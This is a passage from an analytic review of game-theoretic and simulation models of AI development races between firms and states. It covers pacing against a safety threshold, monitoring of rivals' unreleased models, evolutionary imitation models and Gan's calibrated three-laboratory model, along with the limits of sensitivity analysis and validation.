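A larger D deters the team if the bracket is positive, has no effect if it is zero, and encourages the team if it is negative. The payoffs can be identical in all three cases. For example, if a safe win is worth 10, a loss 0 and a disaster −100, both players in the preemption model go ahead when π = 0.8, I = 1 and the rival is sure to launch. The same three values give an enmity of 0.09 in the 2013 model, where two teams with µ = 1 and public information run only a 9 percent risk of disaster. Teams in that model choose how careful to be, so a team that wins by cutting its precautions has made disaster more likely.

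Other models make the bracket positive in different ways. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does there is no disaster. A severe enough disaster therefore makes pausing worthwhile even against a racing rival, and the severity required falls when winning brings a smaller advantage. The bracket is positive but small in Gan's model of three laboratories, where one that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that a joint slowdown would remove. According to Gan, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models firms that keep adjusting their speed, finds that high risk rules out racing.

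A negative expected value is therefore weak evidence that danger no longer deters anyone. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also race at an expected loss, yet in the illustration based on that model each still spends most of its budget on safety. To tell whether the prospect of a larger disaster would slow a real race, one would need to know what each team expects its rivals to do if it holds back, and how safe it thinks the rivals' technology is.

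## Letting teams act and react over time

In most of the models so far, each team chooses only once. It cannot wait until it understands the technology better or respond to what a rival does. In models that allow waiting and responding, some of the earlier conclusions still hold and others are reversed.

### Waiting for a safer version

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race between two states that can wait before using a technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or, at level 2, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology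 and wins without risking disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, so e measures enmity on the same scale as before.

Take two states tied at level 2. If both wait for mastery, each has an even chance of losing, so each expects −e/2. Suppose an attempt with the weaker version ends the race with probability ρ, by victory or by disaster, and causes a disaster with probability δ. Trying it early saves a state ρ·e/2 and costs it δ, so both wait only if

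e·ρ ≤ 2δ.

With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, states no longer wait once e exceeds 0.04. Even fairly friendly states will not wait for complete safety if they already have a version that is nearly safe.

A state one level behind has worse options because its best version performs only as well as the leader's weaker one but carries the full risk of a new technology. Suppose that risk is 15 percent per attempt, against 1 percent for the leader's weaker version. An attempt with either of these versions ends the race half the time, and one with the leader's most powerful version ends it 65 percent of the time. Suppose also that research is so slow that the states' positions hardly ever change. When enmity is low (e = 0.2), the laggard waits, the leader uses its weaker version, and the overall risk of disaster is about 2 percent, the same as in a tie. At e = 0.5, the laggard would rather risk an attempt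 than wait and lose. The leader then has to worry about the laggard's accidents as well as its victory, so it switches to its own most powerful version to try to finish first. The overall risk rises to 25 percent, while two tied states with the same enmity would still face only 2 percent.

A wide gap made the race safer in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, it does so only if the laggard is not very hostile or has little chance of winning by gambling. When enmity is moderate, the risk rises if the laggard catches up, because it then has a version of the technology worth using. The 2013 conclusion about enmity still holds, since more enmity never lowers the risk in their model. They report that the main results also hold with three or more states, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

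Their other main result concerns safety research. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state starts a level behind. The table gives the overall risk, calculated from their equations, for three values of the risk from using the most powerful version.

| Risk per attempt with the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they become level | 4% |
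| 19% | The leader uses the weaker version, and both use the most powerful if they become level | 10% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 17% |

In this case, making the most powerful version safer increases the overall risk, because the states become willing to use it. Even if its risk fell to 5 percent, the same as the weaker version's, the overall risk would still be slightly above 5 percent. But where the states already use their most powerful version at every stage, further safety improvements lower the overall risk.

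When there are several equilibria, all these results describe the one with the lowest risk. They also leave out promises and threats, because each state bases its choices only on current knowledge levels, not on its rival's past behavior.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a race with no finish line, in which two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, disaster strikes at a hazard rate λ and permanently ends both firms' profits.

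A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's, with α greater than β. (These symbols are unrelated to the α and β in earlier models.) Development costs the firms nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down. The firms discount future profit at rate r.

The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level on the threshold advance together at speed g. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader does whatever is best for itself until then.

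The theorem is easiest to follow when the hazard rate is the same everywhere above the threshold. For two level firms starting on the threshold, the value of each course, per unit of current profit, is

both race: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Racing gives both firms extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and exposes them to the hazard λ. Pacing is therefore better for both when λ exceeds that amount. Below that cutoff, pacing cannot last, because either firm can abandon it and do at least as well as if both had raced.

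The cutoff is higher for a leader on the threshold whose rival races regardless. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth but avoids the hazard for a while. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same amount either way, so β doesn't affect the choice. Once λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader prefers to slow down, and racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

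With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The discount rate affects the payoffs in the table but not the cutoffs. The table uses r = 3, as the paper does in several examples.

| Hazard rate | Both race | Both pace | Equilibrium patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.50 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

Exactly at a cutoff, both patterns are equilibria. "Only" applies just to these two patterns, since the firms might follow others. In part of the middle region, for example, both firms can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

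These hazard rates are high. If a year of full-speed development by one firm alone would double its profit, and β is half of α, the two cutoffs correspond to a 16 and a 29 percent chance of disaster within a year. One reason the rates are so high is that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9. Greater rivalry between the firms (a larger β) also helps. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25, because racing together is less rewarding when each firm's progress takes more from the other. This is compatible with the 2013 result on enmity, which seems opposite, because the two parameters measure different things. Enmity widens the gap between winning and losing, which is the reason to hurry in a race with a finish line. When rivals stay in business and keep harming each other, a larger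 β also makes a truce more valuable.

### Why one firm cannot slow the race alone

In the middle region, both firms prefer pacing, but racing is also an equilibrium. At λ = 0.75, pacing is worth 10 percent more to each firm than racing. If they race, a disaster will eventually happen, with a 50 percent chance that it happens within 0.92 units of time.

Suppose the firms are equally capable and one expects the other to race whatever happens. If the first firm slows down, its rival moves ahead. Since the danger depends only on the more capable firm, the firm that slowed down loses profit without changing the danger.

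A firm with a lead can remove the danger, but only until its rival catches up. Suppose it is on the threshold, with a lead of 0.1 units of capability. If it slows to speed 0.5 while its rival goes at full speed, the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. The leader's payoff then depends on what happens when they meet:

- If the leader never slows down, it gets 0.364.
- If it slows down and the rival keeps racing after they meet, it gets 0.350.
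- If it slows down and the rival then paces with it, it gets 0.370.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a similar example with a hazard that rises with the distance above safety. Slowing down alone yields 0.3396, while racing yields 0.3448. The loss is small in both examples and comes from the firm's expectation about its rival, so changing that expectation would be enough to change the outcome, even if payoffs stayed the same. This is the trust dilemma from the payoff table with c = 3, except that each firm's belief about the other now matters at every date.

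Even in a pacing equilibrium, firms do not pace from every starting point. In the same example, a leader that is more than 0.13 units ahead prefers to race forever, even though its rival would pace after catching up. A lead of that size means a profit about 48 percent higher than the rival's. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

Firms can also go so far past the threshold that they no longer turn back. Pausing gives safety time to catch up, but the firms remain exposed to danger from systems already above the threshold while they wait. At λ = 0.75, two level firms that have raced past the threshold for just 0.085 units of time are better off continuing than waiting, although the chance of disaster over that stretch was only 6 percent. At λ = 1.5, they reach this point later, after 0.23 units of time. So "pacing only" describes what firms do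 near the threshold and does not guarantee that a dangerous race already under way will stop.

Having several equilibria also weakens the comparative statics. A higher hazard can turn racing into pacing, but firms already racing in the middle region may continue, and disaster then comes sooner. Lowering the hazard from 1.5 to 0.75 can also do harm, because firms that would have paced safely may start to race, much as states in Stafford and colleagues' model start to use a technology once it becomes safer. Faster progress of the safety threshold doesn't have this drawback, because it favours pacing throughout.

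### When danger deters and when it cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a disaster shared by everyone cancels out of the decision to launch. The same argument holds in the newer model when a firm is level with a rival that will race regardless, although the two models' results seem to conflict. Slowing down would not change the danger that firm faces, so no hazard rate, however high, would make it slow down.

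The preemption model assumes that a rival launches if the player doesn't, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* the rival reacts according to its own interests. When one of two tied firms slows down, the other becomes the leader, and the danger depends only on the leader's speed. If λ is above the upper cutoff, the new leader prefers to slow down as well. The firm that slowed first can count on this, so a high enough hazard ends the race even though neither firm trusts the other's goodwill.

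Two other assumptions contribute. The preemption model treats a launch as a single irreversible act and assumes that a player that holds back earns nothing from the status quo. Firms that develop gradually, by contrast, already earn profits, which they keep earning while they pause and would lose in a disaster. The preemption model's launch condition also leaves out the safety gained by waiting. Although the model's equations let safety improve with longer research, the condition compares leading and following at the same date and with the same chance of safety.

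In the newer model, a higher probability of disaster deters the firms, whereas the cancelling argument is about a worse disaster. A small extension shows that severity deters them as well. Suppose each firm also loses 0.4 times its current profit flow when disaster strikes, about as much as the future profits it already stands to lose. With r = 3, the two cutoffs then fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.45.

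High risk can also encourage racing if stopping does not remove it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper, model firms that can stop developing but never restart. In the main version, all danger comes from pushing the frontier forward and ends when the firms stop, and a higher hazard always lowers the maximum level that the frontier can reach when each firm sees at once if the other stops. But suppose instead that the danger persists at whatever level the most advanced technology has reached. A firm level with its rival then stops when

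growth in its profit from further development ≤ λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ′ is how fast the hazard rises with capability. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere leaves λ′ unchanged and makes the right-hand side smaller, so the race goes on for longer. Firms that already expect to lose everything have little reason to avoid a bit more danger. A warning that AI is already very dangerous could have this effect if people believed that pausing would not help, while a warning about the next step would strengthen the case for stopping.

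### Observing a rival's internal models

Pacing depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a delay in which a new model stays internal for a time L before deployment. The new model earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. A firm that secretly goes at full speed while its rival paces therefore builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap.

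The table gives the longest lag at which pacing can still be an equilibrium, for α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing is impossible at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

In the middle region, the threat of a race has to outweigh the gains from a secret lead, which grow with the lag. More patient firms can tolerate a longer lag because they care more about the race that would follow. At λ = 0.75, halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises the limit on the lag from 0.27 to 0.63. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, a firm would not want to exceed the threshold even in secret, so observation is unnecessary. The paper suggests that firms could commit to revealing internal progress earlier, for instance by admitting outside evaluators who track their unreleased models.

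*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which two governments agree to pause but could secretly continue. Both prefer mutual restraint to mutual advance, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Neither is willing to pay more for verification than it gains from cooperation. A violator that discounts the future, or may not survive until detection, has less to fear from being caught late, so deterring it takes more monitoring.

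In the static models, by contrast, public information often made races more dangerous, because teams that learned they were level cut their safety. The two results concern different information. In the dynamic model, firms know from the start that they are level, and they later observe whether the other has kept to its pace, while they can still respond.

The two results are compatible, and a real disclosure rule could produce both effects. Regular reports on internal capability would reveal a rival's speed, which supports restraint, but they might also reveal that a supposed leader is nearly level with its rivals. The lag model cannot be used to compare the sizes of these effects, because its firms start with identical, commonly known capabilities.

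Observation can even undermine restraint in a dynamic race. In one version of *Racing to Ruin*, each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. If both firms plan to stop at the same time, each is tempted to keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes this more tempting. Faster detection also makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner, but this benefit may not be enough to restore restraint until detection is much faster. In an example where Fudenberg and Koh put the odds that a rival is rational at 0.09 to 1, stopping together is an equilibrium if detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Below about 0.56, stopping becomes possible again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore be worse than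 none, at least when trust is this low.

### Paying a laggard to stay out

Threats to resume racing can support agreements between unequal teams too. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to the best they can do without one. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology.

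Sharing discoveries may persuade a laggard to stay out of the race when cash payments would not. A leader that pays cash will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard poses no threat, and the leader will then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader has a reason to keep honouring the agreement.

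The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard matters again. In one example with high stakes, both sides cooperate if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader doesn't fear the laggard enough to share. When ordinary discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race anyway. Stafford and Trager also find that deals can survive imperfect monitoring, partly because a little undetected cheating makes an agreement more attractive to the laggard.

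Such deals work only if teams can punish violations later. In this model, nobody knows which discovery will bring the decisive breakthrough, so there is always some race left to resume as punishment. If both sides could see the breakthrough approaching, the threat to resume racing would weaken just when breaking the deal became most tempting.

### Two firms, steady safety progress and a known hazard

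*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms, which affects how high risk ends a race. If one of two tied firms slows down, the other alone controls the danger. With a third firm, two would still be tied after one slowed down, and neither could reduce the danger alone. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* for a maximum capability level extends to more firms, but it relies on each firm seeing immediately when another stops for good.

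The safety threshold also rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. They can wait for safety research but cannot fund more of it, so the model omits the choice between spending on safety and spending on speed that was central to the 2013 model. If accumulating knowledge replaces the threshold, slowing down may not be safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a system in use from the danger of training a more capable one. If all the danger comes from use, changes only with safety knowledge, and counts only until the final milestone, slower development increases the total danger because it adds months of exposure before that milestone.

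Finally, the model assumes that both firms know the hazard rate and the exact threshold. If the true rate is 0.75 but one firm believes it is 0.4, that firm expects 0.42 from racing and 0.40 from pacing, so it races whatever its rival offers. More openness about each other's speed would not help, because the firms disagree about the danger.

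## Simulated populations and calibrated races

In the models so far, teams calculate their best response even when they misjudge the danger. Real teams may simply copy whatever seems to have worked for others. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models races in which strategies spread by imitation. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies a population ends up using, without assuming that anyone works out an equilibrium.

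### Imitation instead of calculation

In the basic version, pairs of teams from a population of 100 race each other over W steps. In each round, a safe team pays a cost c and advances one step, while an unsafe team pays nothing and advances v steps, where v is greater than 1. The two teams share a market benefit b in every round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and they split it if they tie. A monitor may catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing that round. A team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its payoff, and a team that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

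Han and colleagues give each team three possible strategies. An always-safe team takes precautions in every round, an always-unsafe team never does, and a conditionally safe team starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

Teams compare their average payoffs per round. A team that observes another copies its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in payoff)),

where the difference is the other team's payoff minus its own, and β (unrelated to earlier uses of the symbol) measures how strongly success attracts imitators. At β = 0.1, a team copies one that earns 10 more with probability 73 percent, and one that earns the same with probability 50 percent. Occasionally a team tries a strategy at random. In a large population, imitation favours whichever of two strategies earns more against a rival equally likely to use either one.

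In the main example, c = 1, b = 4, v = 1.5 and B = 10,000. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per round and the market is worth only 4, so the market hardly matters. The table gives each team's payoff per round as a multiple of B/W.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | 1.5(1 − p) | 0.75(1 − p) |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 0.5 exceeds 0.75(1 − p), which requires p to be above 0.33. Imitation favours safety only if the top row has the larger total, which requires p to be above 0.78. In general, the boundaries are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). Between them, the population becomes unsafe although every team would earn more if all were safe. Conditional play does not change these boundaries, because a single slow round is enough to lose the prize.

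Fully rational teams would do slightly better than teams that imitate. Mutual safety is an equilibrium once p exceeds 0.67, because a team that cut corners alone would then earn less than 0.5. Mutual recklessness is also an equilibrium, and imitation leads teams to it when p is between 0.67 and 0.78.

When the risk p is below 0.33, Han and colleagues recommend leaving unsafe teams alone, because the speed is worth the danger. This advice depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. If teams cared about the total payoff from a single race, mutual safety would be better at any risk above zero, but imitation would still lead teams to play unsafely up to p = 0.67. Payoffs per round suit teams that go straight from one race to the next, but they are harder to justify for a race that happens once.

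The 2013 conclusion about the number of teams survives the change to imitation. With N teams in each short race, the lower boundary stays where it was and the upper one becomes

1 − 1 / (v × N × (1 + ½ + … + 1/N)).

At v = 1.5, it rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then takes the prize. The model has no parameters for enmity or information, so it cannot test the conclusions about them.

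### Long races and reciprocity

When the race takes 2,500 steps (W = 2,500), the prize is worth as much per round as the market. If it takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and teams care mainly about market income. In a race that long, losing the first round to an unsafe rival barely lowers a conditionally safe team's payoff, and the team can then act unsafely too and keep up.

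With no monitoring, two safe teams each earn 1 per round and two unsafe teams each earn 2(1 − p), so teams earn more when both are safe if p is above 0.5. Always safe play spreads against always unsafe play only if p is above 0.64, but under the published formula, conditionally safe play spreads once p is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, safe behaviour therefore spreads even though the teams would earn more by taking risks, which is why Han and colleagues warn that long races can produce too much caution.

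That boundary rests on an inconsistency in the payoffs. In the paper, a team's risk of disaster is proportional to how often it is unsafe. A conditionally safe team facing an always unsafe one is unsafe in every round but the first, but its payoff in the published table leaves that risk out. With the risk included, conditional play earns the same as unsafe play against an unsafe rival, so the boundary depends on how each does against its own kind. It becomes 0.5, and reciprocity then produces safety exactly when mutual safety is better for the teams.

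The warning about excessive caution still applies when monitoring is good. If the monitor catches unsafe work half the time, always-safe play spreads at any level of risk, even though the teams would earn more from mutual recklessness whenever p is below 0.33. This comparison counts only the teams' average payoff and leaves out anyone else an accident would harm.

### Private disasters

In the main version of the model, a disaster harms only the team that caused it. In a supplement, Han and colleagues let it also destroy some or all of a safe rival's payoff, and they report that the boundaries for short races stay the same. This is because a safe team facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. Payoffs in a short race also cannot fall much below zero, so a disaster is no worse than losing, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in the 2013 model.

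The results change when a disaster is worse than losing the race. Suppose both teams lose as much as the prize is worth in a disaster, and two unsafe teams together face the same probability p of disaster as one. At v = 1.5, the boundaries for short races fall from 0.33 and 0.78 to 0.11 and 0.47. Unsafe play then dies out at much lower risk, because two careful teams avoid a loss that both would otherwise suffer.

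In long races, the supplement's version of shared risk has the opposite effect. Without monitoring, a strategy of always playing safe spreads only if the risk exceeds 0.74 when a rival's disaster wipes out a safe team's payoff, compared with 0.64 when it does not. The threshold is higher because safe teams now suffer from their rivals' accidents, while reckless teams earn the same as before.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* fits a related model with four strategies to human play, and that model also assumes that the risk falls only on the developer who takes it.

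### Races on unequal networks

So far, any team could meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places teams on networks, where each team races against and copies only its neighbours. The paper compares three networks, using only the two unconditional strategies. In the first, every team is connected to every other, as before. The second is a square lattice, in which every team has four neighbours. The third is a scale-free network of 1,000 teams with an average of four links each, in which a few hubs have very many links and most teams have few.

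The lattice changes almost nothing, even when each team has eight neighbours. Scale-free networks reduce unsafe play in short races over much of the range of risk where it is collectively harmful. Cimpeanu and colleagues plot the sizes of these effects in colour maps and curves but give no overall figure. At v = 1.5, the reduction is greatest at risks of about 0.65 to 0.78, and there is none near the bottom of the range. The reduction is larger when a team's neighbours are also linked to each other.

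The advantage arises because the simulation adds up a team's payoffs across all its links. In a short race with p = 0.65, a safe hub with 50 safe neighbours earns 25, again in multiples of B/W. An unsafe hub with safe neighbours earns slightly more, about 26, but its success leads them to copy it, and its payoff then drops to 13. A safe hub can keep its high payoff when its neighbours copy it, so it continues to attract imitators. A team with only two links can never earn more than about 1 at this risk, so it has little influence whatever it does. When the researchers divide each team's payoff by its number of links, the results return to roughly those of the lattice.

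Hubs can also spread behaviour that makes the teams worse off. In long races, scale-free networks sometimes produce more unsafe play where safety would be better. Cimpeanu and colleagues also test what happens when selected teams always play safe. In a long race, making only the largest hub permanently safe, one team in a thousand, leads nearly the whole population to play safe in most runs, even when risk-taking would bring a higher payoff. A short race requires more such teams, and the effect grows with the number of hubs among them.

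These findings are hard to apply to a contest between a few AI laboratories. Each link in the network is a separate race with its own prize, so a hub can win dozens of prizes, whereas the 2013 model has only one. The simulations on scale-free networks run for 10,000 generations, each with 1,000 opportunities to copy a neighbour. A handful of teams in a single race would have few chances to observe a finished race and imitate the winner. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this research, notes that the models consider only the extremes of safe and unsafe development, so they leave out the partial precautions that teams choose in the 2013 model.

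### Putting numbers into a race

Gan's calibrated model again assumes rational teams. Its three laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Computing power doubles every six months, safety research always gets 5 percent of it, and each laboratory chooses how much goes to capability research.

Gan fits four of the model's parameters to targets. He sets the productivity of capability research so that laboratories with a 50 percent research share get through the period in 18 months, and the level of danger so that the probability of catastrophe at that pace is 75 percent. He sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that probability to 40 percent, and the value of a head start so that laboratories choose a 50 percent share when they race. With that value, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's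 odds of winning the prize against a given rival by 2.5.

A laboratory keeps slowing down as long as another month of delay removes enough danger to justify it. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent of its payoff through discounting and 2.5 percent through better odds of winning, or 2.75 percent in total. The laboratory bears only a third of the danger it adds, so it accepts a month's delay only if this lowers the total danger by at least three times 2.75, or 8.25 percentage points. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over time, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.) The table shows this threshold and its consequences when one or both reasons to hurry are absent. The 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's equations.

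| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Share of compute for research | Months | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **Contest, but each laboratory bears all the danger it adds** | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| **No contest, but each bears only a third** | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule gives capability research almost nothing, yet the laboratories still finish in under six years because computing power keeps doubling. By month 69 they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so the result depends on growth continuing far beyond the 18 months of the original scenario. A more modest rule, delaying arrival by at most 12 months, would set the research share at 7.7 percent and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

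In the same calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. It stops rising after four because the laboratories are already spending everything except the fixed 5 percent on research. Each added laboratory brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Immediate publication of all capability findings slows the three laboratories to the pace of the common rule and leaves about half the risk that remains when only the contest is removed. If just one laboratory adopts the common rule's research share, the risk falls only to 57 percent, although its rivals slow down somewhat in response.

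The laboratories' response offsets part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk at the original pace falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories then raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the risk back up to 66 percent.

### How much of the race the contest explains

The table also shows why the importance of the contest depends on which of the two forces is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories already bear all the danger they add, the risk starts at 33 percent, and removing the contest closes only 39 percent of that gap.

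Neither order is more correct, because the two forces multiply. Bearing a third of the danger triples the effect of every private reason to hurry, including the contest. This joint effect is attributed to the contest only when the contest comes first.

The assumed danger also matters. Gan refits the model for a catastrophe probability of 25 percent at full speed, keeping the laboratories' chosen research share at 50 percent.

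| Catastrophe probability at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| **25%** | 69% | 20% | 44% |

When the danger is lower, a month of delay removes less of it, so a smaller prize is enough to make the laboratories race. When the contest is removed first, its share falls to 35 percent at a full-speed risk of 15 percent and to zero at about 11.8 percent. Below that risk, the laboratories would choose more than 50 percent research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although an estimate that assumes a full-speed race should probably be higher than a general one.

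### Where the calibration breaks down

Delay gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to the systems already in use. At a 50 percent research share in an 18-month period, an extra month removes 10.8 points of danger through added knowledge and adds 2.6 through exposure. If the period lasts nine months and the total risk is still 75 percent, the danger per month is much higher. An extra month then adds 6.4 points through exposure, while added knowledge removes 11.0, almost the same as before.

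As a result, in the nine-month case, the net benefit of delay peaks at a 16 percent research share and falls beyond it. Gan can still choose a head start that makes the gains and losses from a small change balance at 50 percent, but that share is then worse for a laboratory than any nearby share. A laboratory would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could. The same problem rules out every period shorter than about 13 months. The calibration also fails if the pause target is above about 49 percent, which is not far from the 40 percent Gan uses.

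The 13-month limit is a serious restriction because shorter periods are plausible. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project, whose example supplied the 18 months, has median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the same period, so some of its medians are too short for the calibration to work.

The conclusion about the contest is more robust than the fitted pace. If Gan keeps the original value of a head start and lets the laboratories choose any pace, removing the contest first closes 91 or 92 percent of the gap for every period length tested, from 9 to 36 months at the original pace. But the laboratories no longer choose 50 percent research. They choose the maximum of 95 percent when the length is 9 or 12 months, and 33 percent when it is 36. With the original 18 months, halving the value of a head start cuts the research share to 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent.

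### Changing inputs one at a time or together

Most of these checks change one input and keep the other assumptions. In the main set, Gan also refits the model after each change, and the contest's share when it is removed first stays between 69 and 96 percent. Such one-at-a-time analysis is popular because it is easy to interpret, since any change in the result must come from the changed input.

Varying one input at a time misses most combinations of inputs. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, illustrate this with a cube whose sides represent the ranges of three inputs. Moving from the centre along one axis at a time never reaches a corner, and every point tested lies within a sphere that just fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube, but with ten inputs the equivalent sphere fills only a quarter of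 one percent of the space. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of models for investment under uncertainty, also criticises one-at-a-time methods for missing the joint effects of inputs.

Gan's model contains such a joint effect. The calibration works with five laboratories and a full-speed risk of 75 percent, where the contest's share is 83 percent. It also works with three laboratories and a risk of 15 percent, but it fails with five laboratories and a risk of 15 percent. At that risk, a month of delay at the 50 percent research share removes only 0.97 points of danger. Five laboratories that each bear a fifth of the danger would need it to remove five times 0.25, or 1.25 points, even without a contest, so they would choose a faster pace than the 50 percent share gives. The lowest full-speed risk at which the calibration works rises from 11.8 percent with three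 laboratories to about 19 percent with five.

A joint, or global, analysis varies all the inputs at once, usually by drawing many random combinations from plausible ranges. The spread of results shows how uncertain the output is. Statistical methods can estimate how much of that uncertainty comes from each input and how much from interactions between inputs. Saltelli and colleagues add that such an analysis often reveals errors in a model, because it runs the equations under conditions the modeller never tried.

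Choosing the ranges still requires judgment, and the inputs may be related. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the source of Gan's example, treats faster progress as riskier, so shortening the period to nine months while holding the risk at 75 percent may describe an unlikely case. A joint analysis that drew the two inputs independently would include many such cases. It would also use the same equations, in which the laboratories in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole period and cannot alter their spending on safety. No range of parameter values can show what would happen if they could.

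### Why scenario judgments cannot validate a model

Validating a model requires comparing its results with observations that the modeller did not use to build it. Gan's racing case cannot provide such a test, because Gan fitted four numbers to four targets and the model reproduces all four by construction. If the period had been 24 months instead of 18, Gan would have matched it by fitting a slightly more valuable head start. A real race that took exactly 18 months would support the forecast, but it would not show that a contest for a prize had caused the speed.

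The targets are also illustrative figures rather than observations. The AI Futures Project gives the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 40 percent "for the sake of example" and describes itself as "highly uncertain" about how fast progress will be and how hard AI will be to control. Its 40 percent is an estimate for a system of risk assessments that keeps the United States ahead of China, but Gan applies it to a 12-month pause and acknowledges that this is an assumption.

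Saltelli and colleagues cite the historian Naomi Oreskes, who argues that a model's prediction tests a theory only if its failure could refute the theory. When a complicated model fails, it may be unclear whether the theory, the inputs or the calculations are at fault. A calibration can still expose inconsistent judgments, even when it cannot show which of them is wrong. For example, the 13-month limit means that a nine-month period, a 75 percent risk and a stable 50 percent research share cannot all be true if Gan's other assumptions are.

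The productivity of safety research is the input that most needs measuring. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, as Gan (2026) points out in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. That paper looks for policies that would work for every productivity a regulator cannot rule out. One example combines a ceiling on danger of about 1 percent a month with a delay of at most 12 months. To meet both limits, the most advanced system would need enough safety knowledge to cut its danger to one fifty-seventh. At the fitted productivity, this would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If the true productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value, no policy can meet both limits.

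## What agreement among models can prove

Calibration could not validate Gan's model, and no other race model has passed a test against independent data. Modellers can still compare their models with one another, and a conclusion that follows from several models with different assumptions may seem more trustworthy. The ecologist Levins (1966) made the classic argument for trusting such conclusions in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*.

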